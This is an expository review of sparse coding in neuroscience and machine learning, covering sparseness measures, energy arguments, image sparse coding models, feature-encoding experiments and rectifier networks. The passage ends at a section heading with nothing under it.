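# Sparse Representations in Neural Networks and the Brain: Do They Help Learning, and Is Sparse Coding an Established Principle?

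## What a sparse representation is and why it might help

In a sparse representation, only a few units out of many are active for any given input. In a brain, the units are neurons, and their activity is usually measured by firing rate, the number of electrical impulses ("spikes") a neuron emits per second. In an artificial neural network, the units are simple computing elements arranged in layers. Each unit applies a fixed function to a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below, and the result is its activation. The representation of a photograph or a smell is the full list of firing rates or activations it evokes in one brain area or layer.

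The simplest way for later stages to use that list is through a linear readout, a unit that multiplies each activity by a weight and adds up the products. For yes-or-no tasks, it then compares the total with a threshold. Much of the theory of sparse codes concerns what a linear readout can learn from a list that is mostly zeros.

Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, place sparse codes between the extremes of local and dense codes. In a local code, each item has its own unit, as each letter has its own key on a keyboard. In a dense code, about half of the units are active for each item. The average fraction of active units is called the coding level, so a low coding level means a sparse code.

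Berkes, White and Fiser (2009) called the view that the brain prefers sparse codes "one of the most established ideas in computational neuroscience", but they disputed it in the same paper, *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*.

### Kinds of sparsity

In machine learning, "sparsity" often refers to weights, the strengths of the connections between units. A network has sparse weights when many of its connections are zero, and the same connections are zero for every input. Activation sparsity means that many hidden units (the ones between input and output) produce zero, with a different set doing so for each input. A network can have either property without the other. For example, *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (Nong and Ledent, 2026) proves a limit on the gap between a network's error on its training data and its error on new data.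 For a given depth and amount of data, this limit grows with the square root of the number of non-zero connections. The theorem links weight sparsity to generalisation, but it would apply equally to a network whose units were all active for every input.

Sparse activity should also be distinguished from sparse coding. Sparse activity is the observation that few units respond. Sparse coding is the stronger hypothesis that the system represents its input as accurately as it can while using as little activity as possible (Zylberberg and DeWeese, 2013, *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*). Without the accuracy requirement, a system with no activity at all would fit the definition. Low activity alone is weak evidence for sparse coding, because the neurons may simply be selective, a possibility Berkes and colleagues note, or their energy may be limited.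 *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*, a 2026 review, describes models in which a metabolic cost pushes responses toward lower rates.

Sparseness can also be measured in two ways. Population sparseness measures how far the response to one stimulus is concentrated in a few neurons, while lifetime sparseness measures how far one neuron's responses are concentrated on a few stimuli. Two codes with ten neurons, ten stimuli and 10% average activity show the difference. In the first, all the neurons fire for one stimulus and stay silent for the other nine. Each neuron is as selective as it could be, so lifetime sparseness is at its maximum, but population sparseness for the one effective stimulus is zero. In the second, a single neuron fires for every stimulus and the other nine never fire. Population sparseness is at its maximum for every stimulus, but the active neuron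 has a lifetime sparseness of zero, and the code is useless because all ten stimuli produce the same response.

The two kinds of sparseness agree on average when neurons respond independently of one another, but real neurons don't. This has been a practical problem because physiologists for a long time mostly recorded one cell at a time. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, conceded that they knew more about how narrowly neurons were tuned than about sparseness itself.

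### Measuring sparseness

The commonest graded measure goes back to Treves and Rolls (1991), in *What determines the capacity of autoassociative memories in the brain?*. Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, gave it the form now in use, which runs from 0 (not sparse) to 1 (as sparse as possible). For N neurons with firing rates r,

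S = (1 − mean(r)² / mean(r²)) / (1 − 1/N)

If one of ten neurons fires at 10 spikes per second and the other nine are silent, the mean rate is 1, and its square is also 1. The mean of the squared rates is 100/10 = 10, so the ratio is 0.1 and S = 0.9/0.9 = 1. The table gives the same calculation for other patterns, along with a cruder measure, the share of neurons whose rate falls below a threshold.

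| Pattern across ten neurons | Total spikes per second | Treves-Rolls sparseness | Share below a threshold of 3 | Share below a threshold of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 10, nine silent | 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Five at 10, five silent | 50 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All ten at 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One at 15, nine at 5 | 60 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.9 |

The bottom row is the top row with a baseline of 5 added to every neuron. One neuron still fires exactly 10 spikes per second more than the rest, but the Treves-Rolls value drops from 1 to 0.22, and the threshold measure gives either 0 or 0.9 depending on where the experimenter sets the threshold. Whether the response counts as sparse therefore depends on the measure, and the appropriate measure depends on which benefit of sparseness is being considered. Baseline spikes use energy, so they have to be counted if the benefit is lower energy use.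 If the benefit is easier linear readout, a constant baseline can be ignored because the readout can cancel it by shifting its threshold.

Including or excluding baseline activity affects published sparseness figures. *Passive Exposure Sparsifies Neural Activity in the Primary Visual Cortex* (Homann, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports a population sparseness of 0.82 in mice, excluding baseline activity because the images might not have been driving it. The reason is sensible, but the figure is not comparable with those from laboratories that included the baseline.

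The Treves-Rolls value stays the same when every rate is multiplied by the same factor, although doubling the rates doubles the number of spikes. An exponential distribution of rates gives a value of 0.5, so that value does not mean that half the neurons are active. Foldiak and Endres note that observed rates are often roughly exponential.

Measured sparsity also depends on the time window. *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception* (2025) puts the average firing rate across the human brain at about one spike per second, which means 99.9% of neurons are silent in any given millisecond. If spikes occurred at random at that rate, only about 37% of neurons would be silent over a full second.

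### How many patterns, and how far apart

With 100 units that are each either on or off, there are 100 possible patterns if exactly one unit is on (a local code), about 75 million if exactly five are on (a sparse code), and 2^100, or roughly 10^30, if any number can be on (a dense code). Going from one active unit to five therefore adds a great many patterns, but the total is still a tiny fraction of what a dense code allows. *Local processors*, a 2026 review, credits sparse coding with "a vast number of unique representations", which is true compared with a local code but not with a dense one.

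The lost capacity may not matter much. Foldiak and Endres estimate that about 40 on-off neurons with a fully dense code could give every moment of a lifetime its own pattern, and a brain has billions of neurons.

In return, sparse codes reduce the overlap between patterns. If two unrelated random patterns each have a fraction f of the units active, they share, on average, a fraction f of their active units. Among 1,000 units, two such patterns share about 250 of their 500 active units at a coding level of 50%, but only two or three of their 50 at 5%.

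*A compressed code for memory discrimination* (2025) describes pattern separation as the transformation of similar inputs into more distinct outputs. A threshold can do this without any learning. Suppose the drive to each unit follows a bell curve, and the drives from two similar stimuli have a correlation of 0.5. The two stimuli share about 67% of their active units if the threshold lets the top half of the units respond, but only about 24% if it lets the top 5% respond. That is still nearly five times the overlap expected by chance, so the outputs still reflect some of the similarity.

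### The claimed benefits and the suspected costs

Horace Barlow, a vision physiologist, gave the idea its classic statement in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972). One of the "dogmas" he proposed there is that sensory systems represent the stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons. According to *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance* (2026), Barlow's first formulation of efficient coding was mainly about removing redundancy from signals, not saving energy.

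Attwell and Laughlin (2001) quantified the energy argument in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*. They added up the energy used by ion movements in rodent grey matter and attributed 47% of signalling energy to spikes, 34% to the effects of spikes on receiving neurons, and 13% to keeping cells at their resting voltage. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, scaled these estimates to human cortex, where neurons have longer fibres and more synapses. After fixed energy needs are met, the known fuel supply can support an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. If a strong signal is 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, only one neuron in 312 can send one at any moment. If the assumptions all err toward underestimating the energy each spike uses, the average rises to 0.94 spikes per second, which lets about one neuron in 53 send a strong signal at once.

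*Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a 2025 review, reports that sodium entry during a spike is only 25% above the theoretical minimum, whereas the original energy budget assumed four times the minimum. Using the lower figure in Lennie's calculation raises the average firing rate to only about 0.22 spikes per second. The review adds that recycling synaptic vesicles may use more energy than the budgets allowed for, which would lower the rate again.

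So spikes do seem to be scarce, but this limits only their total number, not how they are distributed among neurons. The same total would be enough for every cortical neuron to fire once every six seconds. The estimate that only one in 312 neurons can be active at once holds only if active neurons have to fire at high rates.

Extremely sparse codes can also waste energy, because neurons use energy even when silent. Attwell and Laughlin compare ways of representing 100 conditions. Let R be the energy a neuron uses at rest and A the extra energy it uses when active. A local code, with one neuron per condition, needs 100 neurons and uses 100R + A. Fifteen neurons, two active at a time, give 105 combinations and use 15R + 2A. When A equals R, the local code uses 101R and the 15-neuron code uses 17R. For active cells firing at 4 spikes per second, they found that the most energy-efficient code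 had about 15% of neurons active.

A second benefit is greater memory capacity. *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins, 1969) proposed a network that stores pairs of on-off patterns. All connections start at zero, and storing a pair switches on every connection between an active input and an active output. Recall fails when too many connections are on, because any cue then excites nearly every output. With random patterns at a coding level of 50%, half the connections are on after two or three pairs, while at 5% this takes about 277 pairs. Treves and Rolls found the same tendency in networks with graded firing rates: as the coding level a becomes small, the number of retrievable patterns grows in proportion to 1/(a ln(1/a)). Lowering a from 10% to 1% therefore allows about five times as many patterns. But each pattern carries less information, so the total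 stored barely changes.

The third claimed benefit is linear separability. A linear readout cannot compute "exactly one of these two units is on" from the two units themselves, because no weighted sum puts the two single-unit cases on one side of a threshold and both "none" and "both" on the other. It can do so easily if each of the four combinations has its own unit. Földiák argues that sparse codes let a single layer with a simple learning rule learn a much larger share of input-output mappings in this way. Sparse codes may also be less entangled, with single units standing for single properties of the input. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio included this hoped-for benefit in their 2011 list of sparsity's advantages for artificial networks.

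The drawback is weaker generalisation. Learning carries over from one input to another through the units they share, so less overlap reduces both interference and transfer. In a fully local code, where items share no units, nothing learned about one item helps with any other. Even for memory, more separation is not always better. *Neurogenesis paradoxically decreases both pattern separation and memory interference* (2015) reports simulations in which models with a mixture of young and old neurons outperformed models with sparser, less overlapping codes. Among the models without new neurons, though, a constraint favouring sparse codes did help.

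### What would show that sparsity is the cause

Sparse layers tend to be large. By Földiák's figures, primary visual cortex has about a hundred times as many neurons as the optic nerve has fibres. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body*, a 2024 review, describes the same kind of expansion in the insect brain, an arrangement whose theory goes back to Marr and Albus. If a large sparse layer is compared with a small dense one, any difference in results could come from sparsity or from size. The example of the four combinations has the same problem, because it replaced two units with four.

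Foldiak and Endres point out that mixing the units of a sparse code with an invertible linear transformation can make the code dense. A linear readout can still solve any task it could solve before, because new weights can undo the mixing. Separability must therefore come from the nonlinear step that produced the code rather than from sparsity. Sparsity itself could still make learning faster, or protect old memories from new ones, since those effects depend on which units are silent while the weights change.

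Good evidence would come from experiments that change the coding level while holding the number of units, the inputs and the training fixed. They should both raise and lower the coding level, because the theory predicts that performance falls when a code is too dense or too sparse. This is easy to do in artificial networks, but a common method, the L1 penalty (a training cost proportional to the sum of the activations' absolute values), shrinks the remaining activations as well as setting others to zero. The comparison network's activations should therefore be shrunk too, but not set to zero.

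The effect of sparseness is harder to isolate in animals, because blocking inhibition makes more neurons respond but can also alter noise and timing. If overlap between representations is the problem, the animal should start to confuse similar stimuli but still tell dissimilar ones apart, so this pattern of errors would help identify the cause.

Even a clean result of that kind would leave open whether sparsity is itself a goal for the brain. For it to be a goal, activity would have to be sparser than neurons' selectivity and limited energy already make it, and some process would have to keep it that way.

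## The sparse coding model of natural images, and its codes as features for classifiers

### An image patch as a weighted sum

The best-known sparse coding model takes photographs as its input. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked what a set of units would learn from natural scenes under only the two requirements of sparse coding, accuracy and sparse activity. They described a small patch of an image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, called basis functions:

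I(x, y) = Σ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

Here I is the brightness at each pixel, φᵢ is the i-th pattern (itself a small image), and aᵢ is the activation of unit i, the amount of that pattern in this particular patch. The patterns stay the same from patch to patch and the activations change. Engineers call the whole set of patterns a dictionary. A dictionary is overcomplete if it has more patterns than the input has independent dimensions. Any patch then has infinitely many exact descriptions, and the model needs a rule for choosing among them. Its rule is to minimise a cost:

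E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, summed over pixels. The second term penalizes activity, where λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, and σ sets the scale on which activations count as large. Olshausen and Field tried three penalty functions S, namely |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²), and got similar results with each.

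Training alternates between two steps. In the inference step, the patterns stay fixed while the activations settle at values that minimise the reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty for one patch. Each unit receives a drive that measures how well its pattern matches the patch, calculated by multiplying the two pixel by pixel and adding up the products. Other active units reduce that drive in proportion to their activity and to the overlap between their patterns and the unit's own, while the penalty pulls every activation toward zero. In the learning step, the algorithm subtracts the reconstruction from the patch and adds a little of the remainder to each pattern, in proportion to the unit's activation and averaged over many patches, so a pattern changes only when its unit is active.

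The model can lower the penalty without making the code any sparser, for example by doubling a pattern's brightness and halving its unit's activation. Olshausen and Field prevented this by continually adjusting each pattern's brightness so that all the activations kept the same variance.

### A worked example with two units

Berkes and colleagues illustrate the inference step with one input and two units, related by y = x₁ + 1.3x₂. If y = 2 and we ignore noise, unit 1 alone can account for the input with (x₁, x₂) = (2, 0), unit 2 alone can with (0, 1.54), and the two together can with, for example, (1, 0.77). All three solutions reconstruct the input exactly, so only the penalty distinguishes them.

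| Penalty | (2, 0) | (0, 1.54) | (1, 0.77) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of active units | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of absolute values (L1) | 2.00 | 1.54 | 1.77 |
| Sum of log(1 + (x/σ)²), σ = 0.2 | 4.62 | 4.10 | 6.02 |
| Sum of log(1 + (x/σ)²), σ = 1 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| Sum of squares | 4.00 | 2.37 | 1.59 |

The L1 penalty is lowest for (0, 1.54), because unit 2 accounts for more of the input than unit 1 at the same level of activity. But it is lower for the shared solution (1, 0.77) than for the one-unit solution (2, 0). With a small σ, the logarithmic penalty is lower for both one-unit solutions than for the shared one. With σ = 1, it is lowest for the shared solution, so whether this penalty produces sparse codes depends on the scale of the activations relative to σ. Among exact solutions, a squared penalty is always lowest for a shared one, here about (0.74, 0.97). The discussion of face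 recognition below uses the squared penalty as the non-sparse alternative.

The L1 penalty with λ = 0.2 shows most clearly how the units compete. Unit 2 settles at 1.48, slightly below 1.54 because the penalty shrinks it. Unit 1 has a drive of 2, but unit 2 subtracts 1.3 × 1.48 = 1.92 from it. The remaining 0.08 is below the activation threshold of 0.1 (half of λ), so unit 1 stays at exactly zero. Unit 1 matches the input well, but unit 2 already accounts for nearly all of it, an effect statisticians call "explaining away."

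### Filters like those of simple cells

The model became famous for the patterns it learns. A neuron's receptive field is the arrangement of light and dark regions that makes it respond. Simple cells, a common type of neuron in the primary visual cortex (V1), mostly have receptive fields that are localised (confined to a small region), oriented (selective for edges or bars at one angle) and bandpass (selective for detail of one size).

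Olshausen and Field trained 192 basis functions on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. They first whitened the images, which balances coarse and fine detail, and started from random basis functions. After about 400,000 patch presentations, nearly all the basis functions were localised, oriented and bandpass. The reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance. Kurtosis, a statistic that is high when most values are near zero and a few are large, was 20 for the activations, up from 7 with random basis functions. Even random basis functions gave a fairly sparse code because the inference step suppresses activity whichever basis functions are used.

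Principal component analysis, an older method that finds uncorrelated patterns in order of how much variance they capture, did not produce such filters. On the same kind of images, its patterns spread across the whole patch. The method uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, but an edge is a relation among many pixels.

The match to real cells was good but not exact. The average filter had a bandwidth of 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of spatial frequency) and was 1.3 times as long as it was wide, compared with about 1.5 octaves and a length-to-width ratio of about 2 for simple cells. In *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011) built a version whose units emit spikes and whose connections change using only information available at the synapse. Zylberberg and DeWeese then made a stricter comparison between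 250 receptive fields from macaque monkeys and those of this network, shifting, rotating and resizing each model field to get the best match. As a benchmark, they matched each real field against the other 249 in the same way. The real fields resembled one another only slightly more closely than they resembled the model's.

### What follows from the resemblance

Olshausen and Field concluded that their two requirements were enough to explain the main spatial properties of simple cells. This does not show that sparsity is necessary, and they noted that several other learning algorithms "seem to have the potential to arrive at results like these".

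Several other methods learn filters similar to those of sparse coding. Independent component analysis, which makes its outputs as statistically independent as possible, learns edge-like filters from natural images. So does k-means clustering, which groups whitened patches and represents each group by its average. Predictive coding models, in which higher units predict the activity of lower ones and only the errors travel upward, also learn oriented filters.

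Independent component analysis, k-means and predictive coding are all related to sparse coding. When independent component analysis assumes peaked, heavy-tailed outputs, as it usually does for images, it is close to Olshausen and Field's model without noise or extra units. K-means assigns each patch to a single group, which is a local code, the sparsest possible. Predictive coding reduces a reconstruction error much as sparse coding does, and some versions include a sparsity penalty. Sparsity may therefore still matter even though other methods find similar filters, but we can't tell from the filters which objective the brain follows, if it follows any. Edges are a prominent feature of photographs, and many methods sensitive to more than pairwise correlations will find them. Olshausen and Field wrote that their result should not be surprising, since natural images contain localised, oriented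 structures.

A harder test is to change the visual input. In *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013) trained three sparse coding models on input matching six conditions in which experimenters had reared animals with abnormal visual input. The models reproduced the observed changes in receptive fields in every condition. This is stronger evidence than the match for normal images, because nobody had designed the models around those changes. But all three did about equally well, so the test supports this type of model without showing which of the three is right.

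The sparse coding model also fails to match some properties of simple cells. Some of these cells have no preferred orientation, and according to *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding*, physiologists have found them in all layers of V1. *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?* reports that standard sparse coding produces a much lower percentage of round, "globular" receptive fields than a sparse model in which objects hide one another instead of adding together. Recordings from macaques, ferrets and mice all show high percentages, in line with the occlusion model. The error here seems to lie in the assumption that images are sums, not in the assumption of sparsity.

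### Predictions beyond the filters

The model also predicts how units interact, and it differs more from competing models in this prediction. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, pointed out that when patterns overlap, a unit's response depends on which other units are active. The response is therefore not a simple weighted sum of the pixels, which might explain the mild nonlinearities of real simple cells.

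A stimulus outside a V1 cell's receptive field often changes the cell's response, even though it evokes none by itself. In surround suppression, for example, a cell responds less to a bar or grating when it extends beyond the receptive field. In *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, Zhu and Rozell (2013) obtained a wide variety of such effects from a single sparse coding network. The mechanism is the same as in the two-unit example. A larger stimulus activates neighbouring units, which take over part of what the first unit was representing.

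In that mechanism, two units inhibit each other directly only if their patterns overlap, but in most experiments the effective stimuli extend far beyond the recorded cell's receptive field. *Constrained inference in sparse coding reproduces contextual effects* therefore concludes that the mechanism explains only the effects of small surrounds close to the receptive field, and that a fuller model needs direct connections between units whose patterns do not overlap.

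In *Sparse coding model captures V1 population response statistics to natural movies*, Zhu, Stevenson and colleagues (2013) recorded many V1 neurons at once in anaesthetised cats watching natural movies. They compared the recordings with a sparse coding network and, as a control, with a model in which each cell filters the image separately. Both models reproduced the roughly exponential spread of firing rates, so that spread is not evidence for sparse coding in particular. Only the sparse coding network also reproduced the correlations between neurons, which were weak even when receptive fields overlapped heavily. The data came from just two recording sessions, but the comparison tests competition between units, which distinguishes sparse coding from selectivity alone.

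### Separating the dictionary from the encoder

By the late 2000s, computer vision researchers were using sparse codes as features for recognising objects. They usually learned a dictionary of patterns from unlabelled image patches, used it to encode every patch of an image, combined the codes within each region of the image, for example by averaging ("pooling"), and trained a classifier on the result. Sparse coding did better than vector quantisation, a relative of k-means in which each patch activates only its best-matching pattern. It was unclear whether the advantage came from better patterns or from a better way of encoding patches with them.

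Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, separated the two by pairing each of nine dictionaries with several encoders. Their main tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Each dictionary had 1,600 patterns of 6 by 6 pixels, and a linear classifier received the pooled features. The encoders included full sparse coding and a soft threshold, which computes the match between each pattern and the image patch, subtracts a constant, and sets negative results to zero. Under the soft threshold, units don't compete as they do in sparse coding, so a threshold of 0.1 would leave both units active in the two-unit example above. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the dictionaries.

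| Dictionary | One unit active | Up to ten active | Sparse coding | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 65.8 | 68.6 | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| Randomly chosen patches | 70.1 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 78.1 |
| Learned by sparse coding | 70.8 | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Learned by vector quantisation | 71.4 | 76.0 | 78.7 | 78.9 |

The choice of encoder matters much more than the choice of dictionary, provided the dictionary's patterns come from images. With sparse coding as the encoder, a dictionary of randomly chosen patches scores within about two percentage points of a learned one. On the separate test images, random patches with a soft threshold reached 79.1% accuracy, against 78.8% when sparse coding was used for both the dictionary and the encoder. A larger vector-quantisation dictionary of 6,000 patterns with a soft threshold reached 81.5%, the best published result on CIFAR-10 at the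 time.

This result doesn't show that sparsity is unhelpful, because a soft threshold also produces zeros. *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding* (Denil, 2012) showed mathematically that soft thresholding is a rough form of sparse coding. A standard algorithm for sparse coding repeatedly improves the reconstruction and then applies a soft threshold. If it starts with all activations at zero and stops after one round, its output is the soft-threshold code. So the experiment mostly compares a sparse code that takes a lot of computation with one that takes little.

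The same results do contain a small test of the coding level. For random patches, Coates and Ng also tried a threshold of zero, which leaves exactly half the features active because they store positive and negative matches separately. Accuracy was 76.0%. The best of four higher thresholds gave 78.1%, and allowing only one active unit gave 70.1%. The number of units and the dictionary were the same throughout, so some sparsity helped by about two points and extreme sparsity hurt by much more. (Picking the best of four thresholds flatters the 78.1% slightly, and the one-unit encoder differs in more than its coding level.)

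Full sparse coding had a clearer advantage when labels were scarce. On STL-10, which has few labelled images, it scored 59.0% and the soft threshold scored 54.9%. On Caltech 101, with 30 training images per category and a dictionary learned by sparse coding, it scored 72.6% and the soft threshold scored 67.7%. Adjusting the threshold for each input so that exactly 20 units were active raised the soft threshold's score to 70.1%, closing about half of the gap. Keeping the number of active units steady therefore seems to account for part of the advantage, and competition between units could plausibly account for the rest.

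### Adding sparsity when extracting features

Rigamonti, Brown and Lepetit (2011), in *Are Sparse Representations Really Relevant for Image Classification?*, asked the question more directly. They learned filters with a version of Olshausen and Field's algorithm and then extracted features from new images in two ways. The dense method was convolution, which slides each filter across the image and records how well it matches at every position. The sparse method began with the convolution and then minimised reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. The steps after feature extraction were the same for both. The table gives their results on greyscale CIFAR-10 images with added random speckle, and the share of non-zero features is in brackets.

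| Feature extraction | Accuracy, weak noise | Accuracy, strong noise |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 69.4% (100%) | 60.3% (100%) |
| Penalty weight 0.0001 | 68.7% (83%) | 61.9% (88%) |
| Penalty weight 0.0005 | 67.1% (58%) | 63.5% (69%) |
| Penalty weight 0.001 | 64.5% (43%) | 63.3% (55%) |
| Penalty weight 0.005 | 54.4% (11%) | 59.9% (17%) |

On nearly clean images, accuracy fell steadily as the code became sparser. Under strong noise, a moderate sparsity penalty raised accuracy by about three points, probably because it removes random speckle, which resembles none of the filters. When the noise was instead a random line drawn across each image, sparsity did not help (47.0% against 48.5% for convolution). A line matches the filters very well, so it takes up the sparse code's few active units.

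Recognition depended on how the code was computed as well as on how many units were active. Matching pursuit, a second sparse method, picks filters one at a time by how much error each removes. At the same level of sparsity, it reconstructed images about as well as the L1 method but led to much worse recognition. Rigamonti and colleagues suggest that it fits details of the individual image, which makes members of the same category look less alike.

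They also found that the features were dense after pooling in all their experiments, so the classifier in these pipelines never received a sparse code. This is a problem for the usual argument that sparse codes help because a linear readout can separate them easily.

Their paper concludes that sparsity is still important for learning the filters, but the evidence for this is weaker. The learned filters beat random and hand-designed ones, although the hand-designed filters came close once whitened. The comparison did not include filters learned from images without a sparsity penalty. Coates and Ng's success with randomly chosen patches suggests that exposure to images may matter more than the penalty.

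The two 2011 studies still seem to disagree about encoding, because sparse coding was among the best encoders in one and no better than plain convolution in the other. *On the Relevance of Sparsity for Image Classification* (Rigamonti, Lepetit and colleagues, 2014) traced the difference to how the features were computed. Coates and Ng encoded each overlapping patch separately, so neighbouring codes described many of the same pixels. When Rigamonti and colleagues switched from whole-image convolution to overlapping patches, sparsity improved their results too. The benefit of sparsity in these pipelines therefore depended on the redundancy that overlapping patches introduced.

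### Face recognition with and without the penalty

A popular face recognition method, sparse representation-based classification, uses the training photographs themselves as the dictionary. It represents a new face as a weighted sum of photographs of everyone in the database, with an L1 penalty on the weights so that few photographs contribute. It then picks the person whose weighted photographs reconstruct the face best.

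In *Sparse representation or collaborative representation* (2011), Lei Zhang, Meng Yang and Xiangchu Feng tested whether the L1 penalty was responsible for the method's success. They replaced it with a squared penalty, which spreads the weights over many photographs, and made a small change to the scoring rule. With 300 features per face, both versions scored 97.9% on the Extended Yale B database. On the AR database, which had 700 training photographs of 100 people, the sparse version scored 93.3% and the dense one 93.7%. With only 54 features, the sparse version led on AR by 83.3% to 80.5%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the method worked because it used everyone's photographs together, and that the sparsity of the weights mattered little. The dense version gets its weights from a single matrix multiplication, and on Extended Yale B it was about 39 times faster than the quickest sparse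 solver of equal accuracy.

When people wore disguises, the sparse version was more accurate for sunglasses (87.0% against 68.5%) and the dense version was more accurate for scarves (90.5% against 59.5%). The sparse version also measured reconstruction error differently in this test, so the penalty on the weights may not have caused either gap.

Wu, Jarich and colleagues (2014), in *Collaborative Representation for Classification, Sparse or Non-sparse?*, extended the comparison to textures, leaves, food and people filmed by surveillance cameras. The sparse penalty did better in only two of 13 settings, both surveillance tasks. With about 2,300 training images it scored 73.1% against 69.0%, and with about 4,600 it scored 77.9% against 66.7%. Choosing a few items seems to help when the dictionary is large and full of near-duplicates, which fits the later finding about overlapping patches. However,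 Wu and colleagues used the same penalty weight for both versions. A given weight affects absolute values and squares differently, so tuning each version separately might have changed some of the results.

### What replaced these pipelines

All of these systems fixed their features first, usually without labels, and trained only the last stage for recognition. From 2012 onward, deep convolutional networks displaced them by training every layer together, and transformers later came into use alongside these networks. In 2014, Rigamonti and colleagues described their own pipeline as equivalent to a single layer of a deep convolutional network. The best deep networks now classify more than 99% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with a record 81.5% in 2011.

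Researchers now use dictionary learning in sparse autoencoders, which they train to look for interpretable features inside language models. The soft threshold survived more directly, in the networks that replaced these methods. When training sets both the patterns and the constant that the threshold subtracts, the result is a rectifier unit, the standard component of those networks.

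## Rectifier networks and the original case for sparse hidden layers

In 2010, most neural networks used an S-shaped activation function such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which rises from −1 to 1. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011), Glorot, Bordes and Bengio argued for replacing it with the rectifier, max(0, x), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to exactly zero. With random starting weights, about half of the hidden units output zero for a given input, and training or an L1 penalty can raise that share. The input determines which units are active, and while that set stays the same, the network's output is a linear function of its input.

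### Four arguments for zeros

Glorot and colleagues listed four advantages of sparse hidden layers, including disentangling. In a dense code, almost any change to the input alters most of the activations, but if a code is sparse and also robust to small changes, roughly the same units stay active. Sparsity doesn't guarantee that robustness, since a unit just below its threshold can switch on after a tiny change. Having a stable set of active units is also weaker than having a separate unit for each property of the input. Later researchers tested directly for such separate units.

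The number of active units in a sparse code can also vary with the input, so that a cluttered photograph activates more units than one of a blank wall. Sparse codes should be easier for a linear readout to separate. They can also be distributed, which allows far more possible patterns than a local code.

The same list came with a warning that, for a given number of units, too much sparsity can hurt predictions because it reduces the network's effective capacity.

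### Rectifiers against tanh and softplus

Glorot and colleagues compared the error rates of networks using the rectifier, tanh and softplus, log(1 + eˣ), a smooth curve shaped like the rectifier but always above zero. They did not test the four arguments separately. The image datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, NISTP (distorted characters in 62 classes) and NORB (stereo photographs of toys on cluttered backgrounds). The networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 units, except on NORB, where they had two layers of 4,000 and 2,000 units. Each network was trained both from random weights and after pre-training, in which each layer first learns to reconstruct corrupted inputs without labels. The table gives test error in percent and, in the last column, the average percentage of zeros in the rectifier networks' hidden layers.

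| Dataset | Rectifier | Tanh | Softplus | Rectifier, pre-trained | Tanh, pre-trained | Softplus, pre-trained | Zeros in rectifier layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.43 | 1.57 | 1.77 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50.86 | 52.62 | 53.20 | 49.96 | 50.79 | 49.52 | 72.0 |
| NISTP | 32.64 | 36.46 | 35.48 | 32.86 | 35.89 | 33.27 | 68.0 |
| NORB | 16.40 | 19.29 | 17.68 | 16.46 | 17.66 | 19.19 | 73.8 |

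Without pre-training, the rectifier had the lowest error on all four datasets. With pre-training, it lost its lead on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but kept it on NISTP and NORB. Pre-training mainly gives a network better starting weights, so at least part of the rectifier's advantage seems to come from easier training rather than a better code. The sparsity was also partly deliberate, because training included an L1 penalty on the activations.

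On NORB, Glorot and colleagues also moved gradually from softplus to the rectifier using the function log(1 + e^(αx))/α, which equals softplus when α is 1 and approaches the rectifier as α grows. Error fell from 17.68% at α = 1 to 16.9% at 2, 16.66% at 3, 16.54% at 6, and 16.40% for the rectifier. They took this as a sign that hard zeros don't hurt training and may help it. But the function never outputs an exact zero at finite α, and about 89% of the improvement came by α = 6. Switching from there to the rectifier, which does output exact zeros, reduced error by 0.14 points, or about 80 of the 58,320 test images. Outputs close to zero might still matter (at α = 6, an input of −1 gives 0.0004), but this experiment can't isolate their effect because raising α also increases the slope for positive inputs, from 0.73 to nearly 1 at an input of 1.

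In the text experiment, networks predicted the ratings of restaurant reviews, from one to five stars. The input recorded which of 5,000 words each review contained, on average only 0.6% of them. The typical error was 0.746 stars with three rectifier layers, 0.774 with three tanh layers, 0.807 with one rectifier layer and 0.885 with no hidden layer. Glorot and colleagues suggested that sparse internal codes suit sparse inputs. However, the rectifier networks' codes were dense by the usual definition. Only 53.9% of activations were zero in the three-layer network, which is close to what random weights produce, and 28.9% in the one-layer network.

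### Varying the share of zeros

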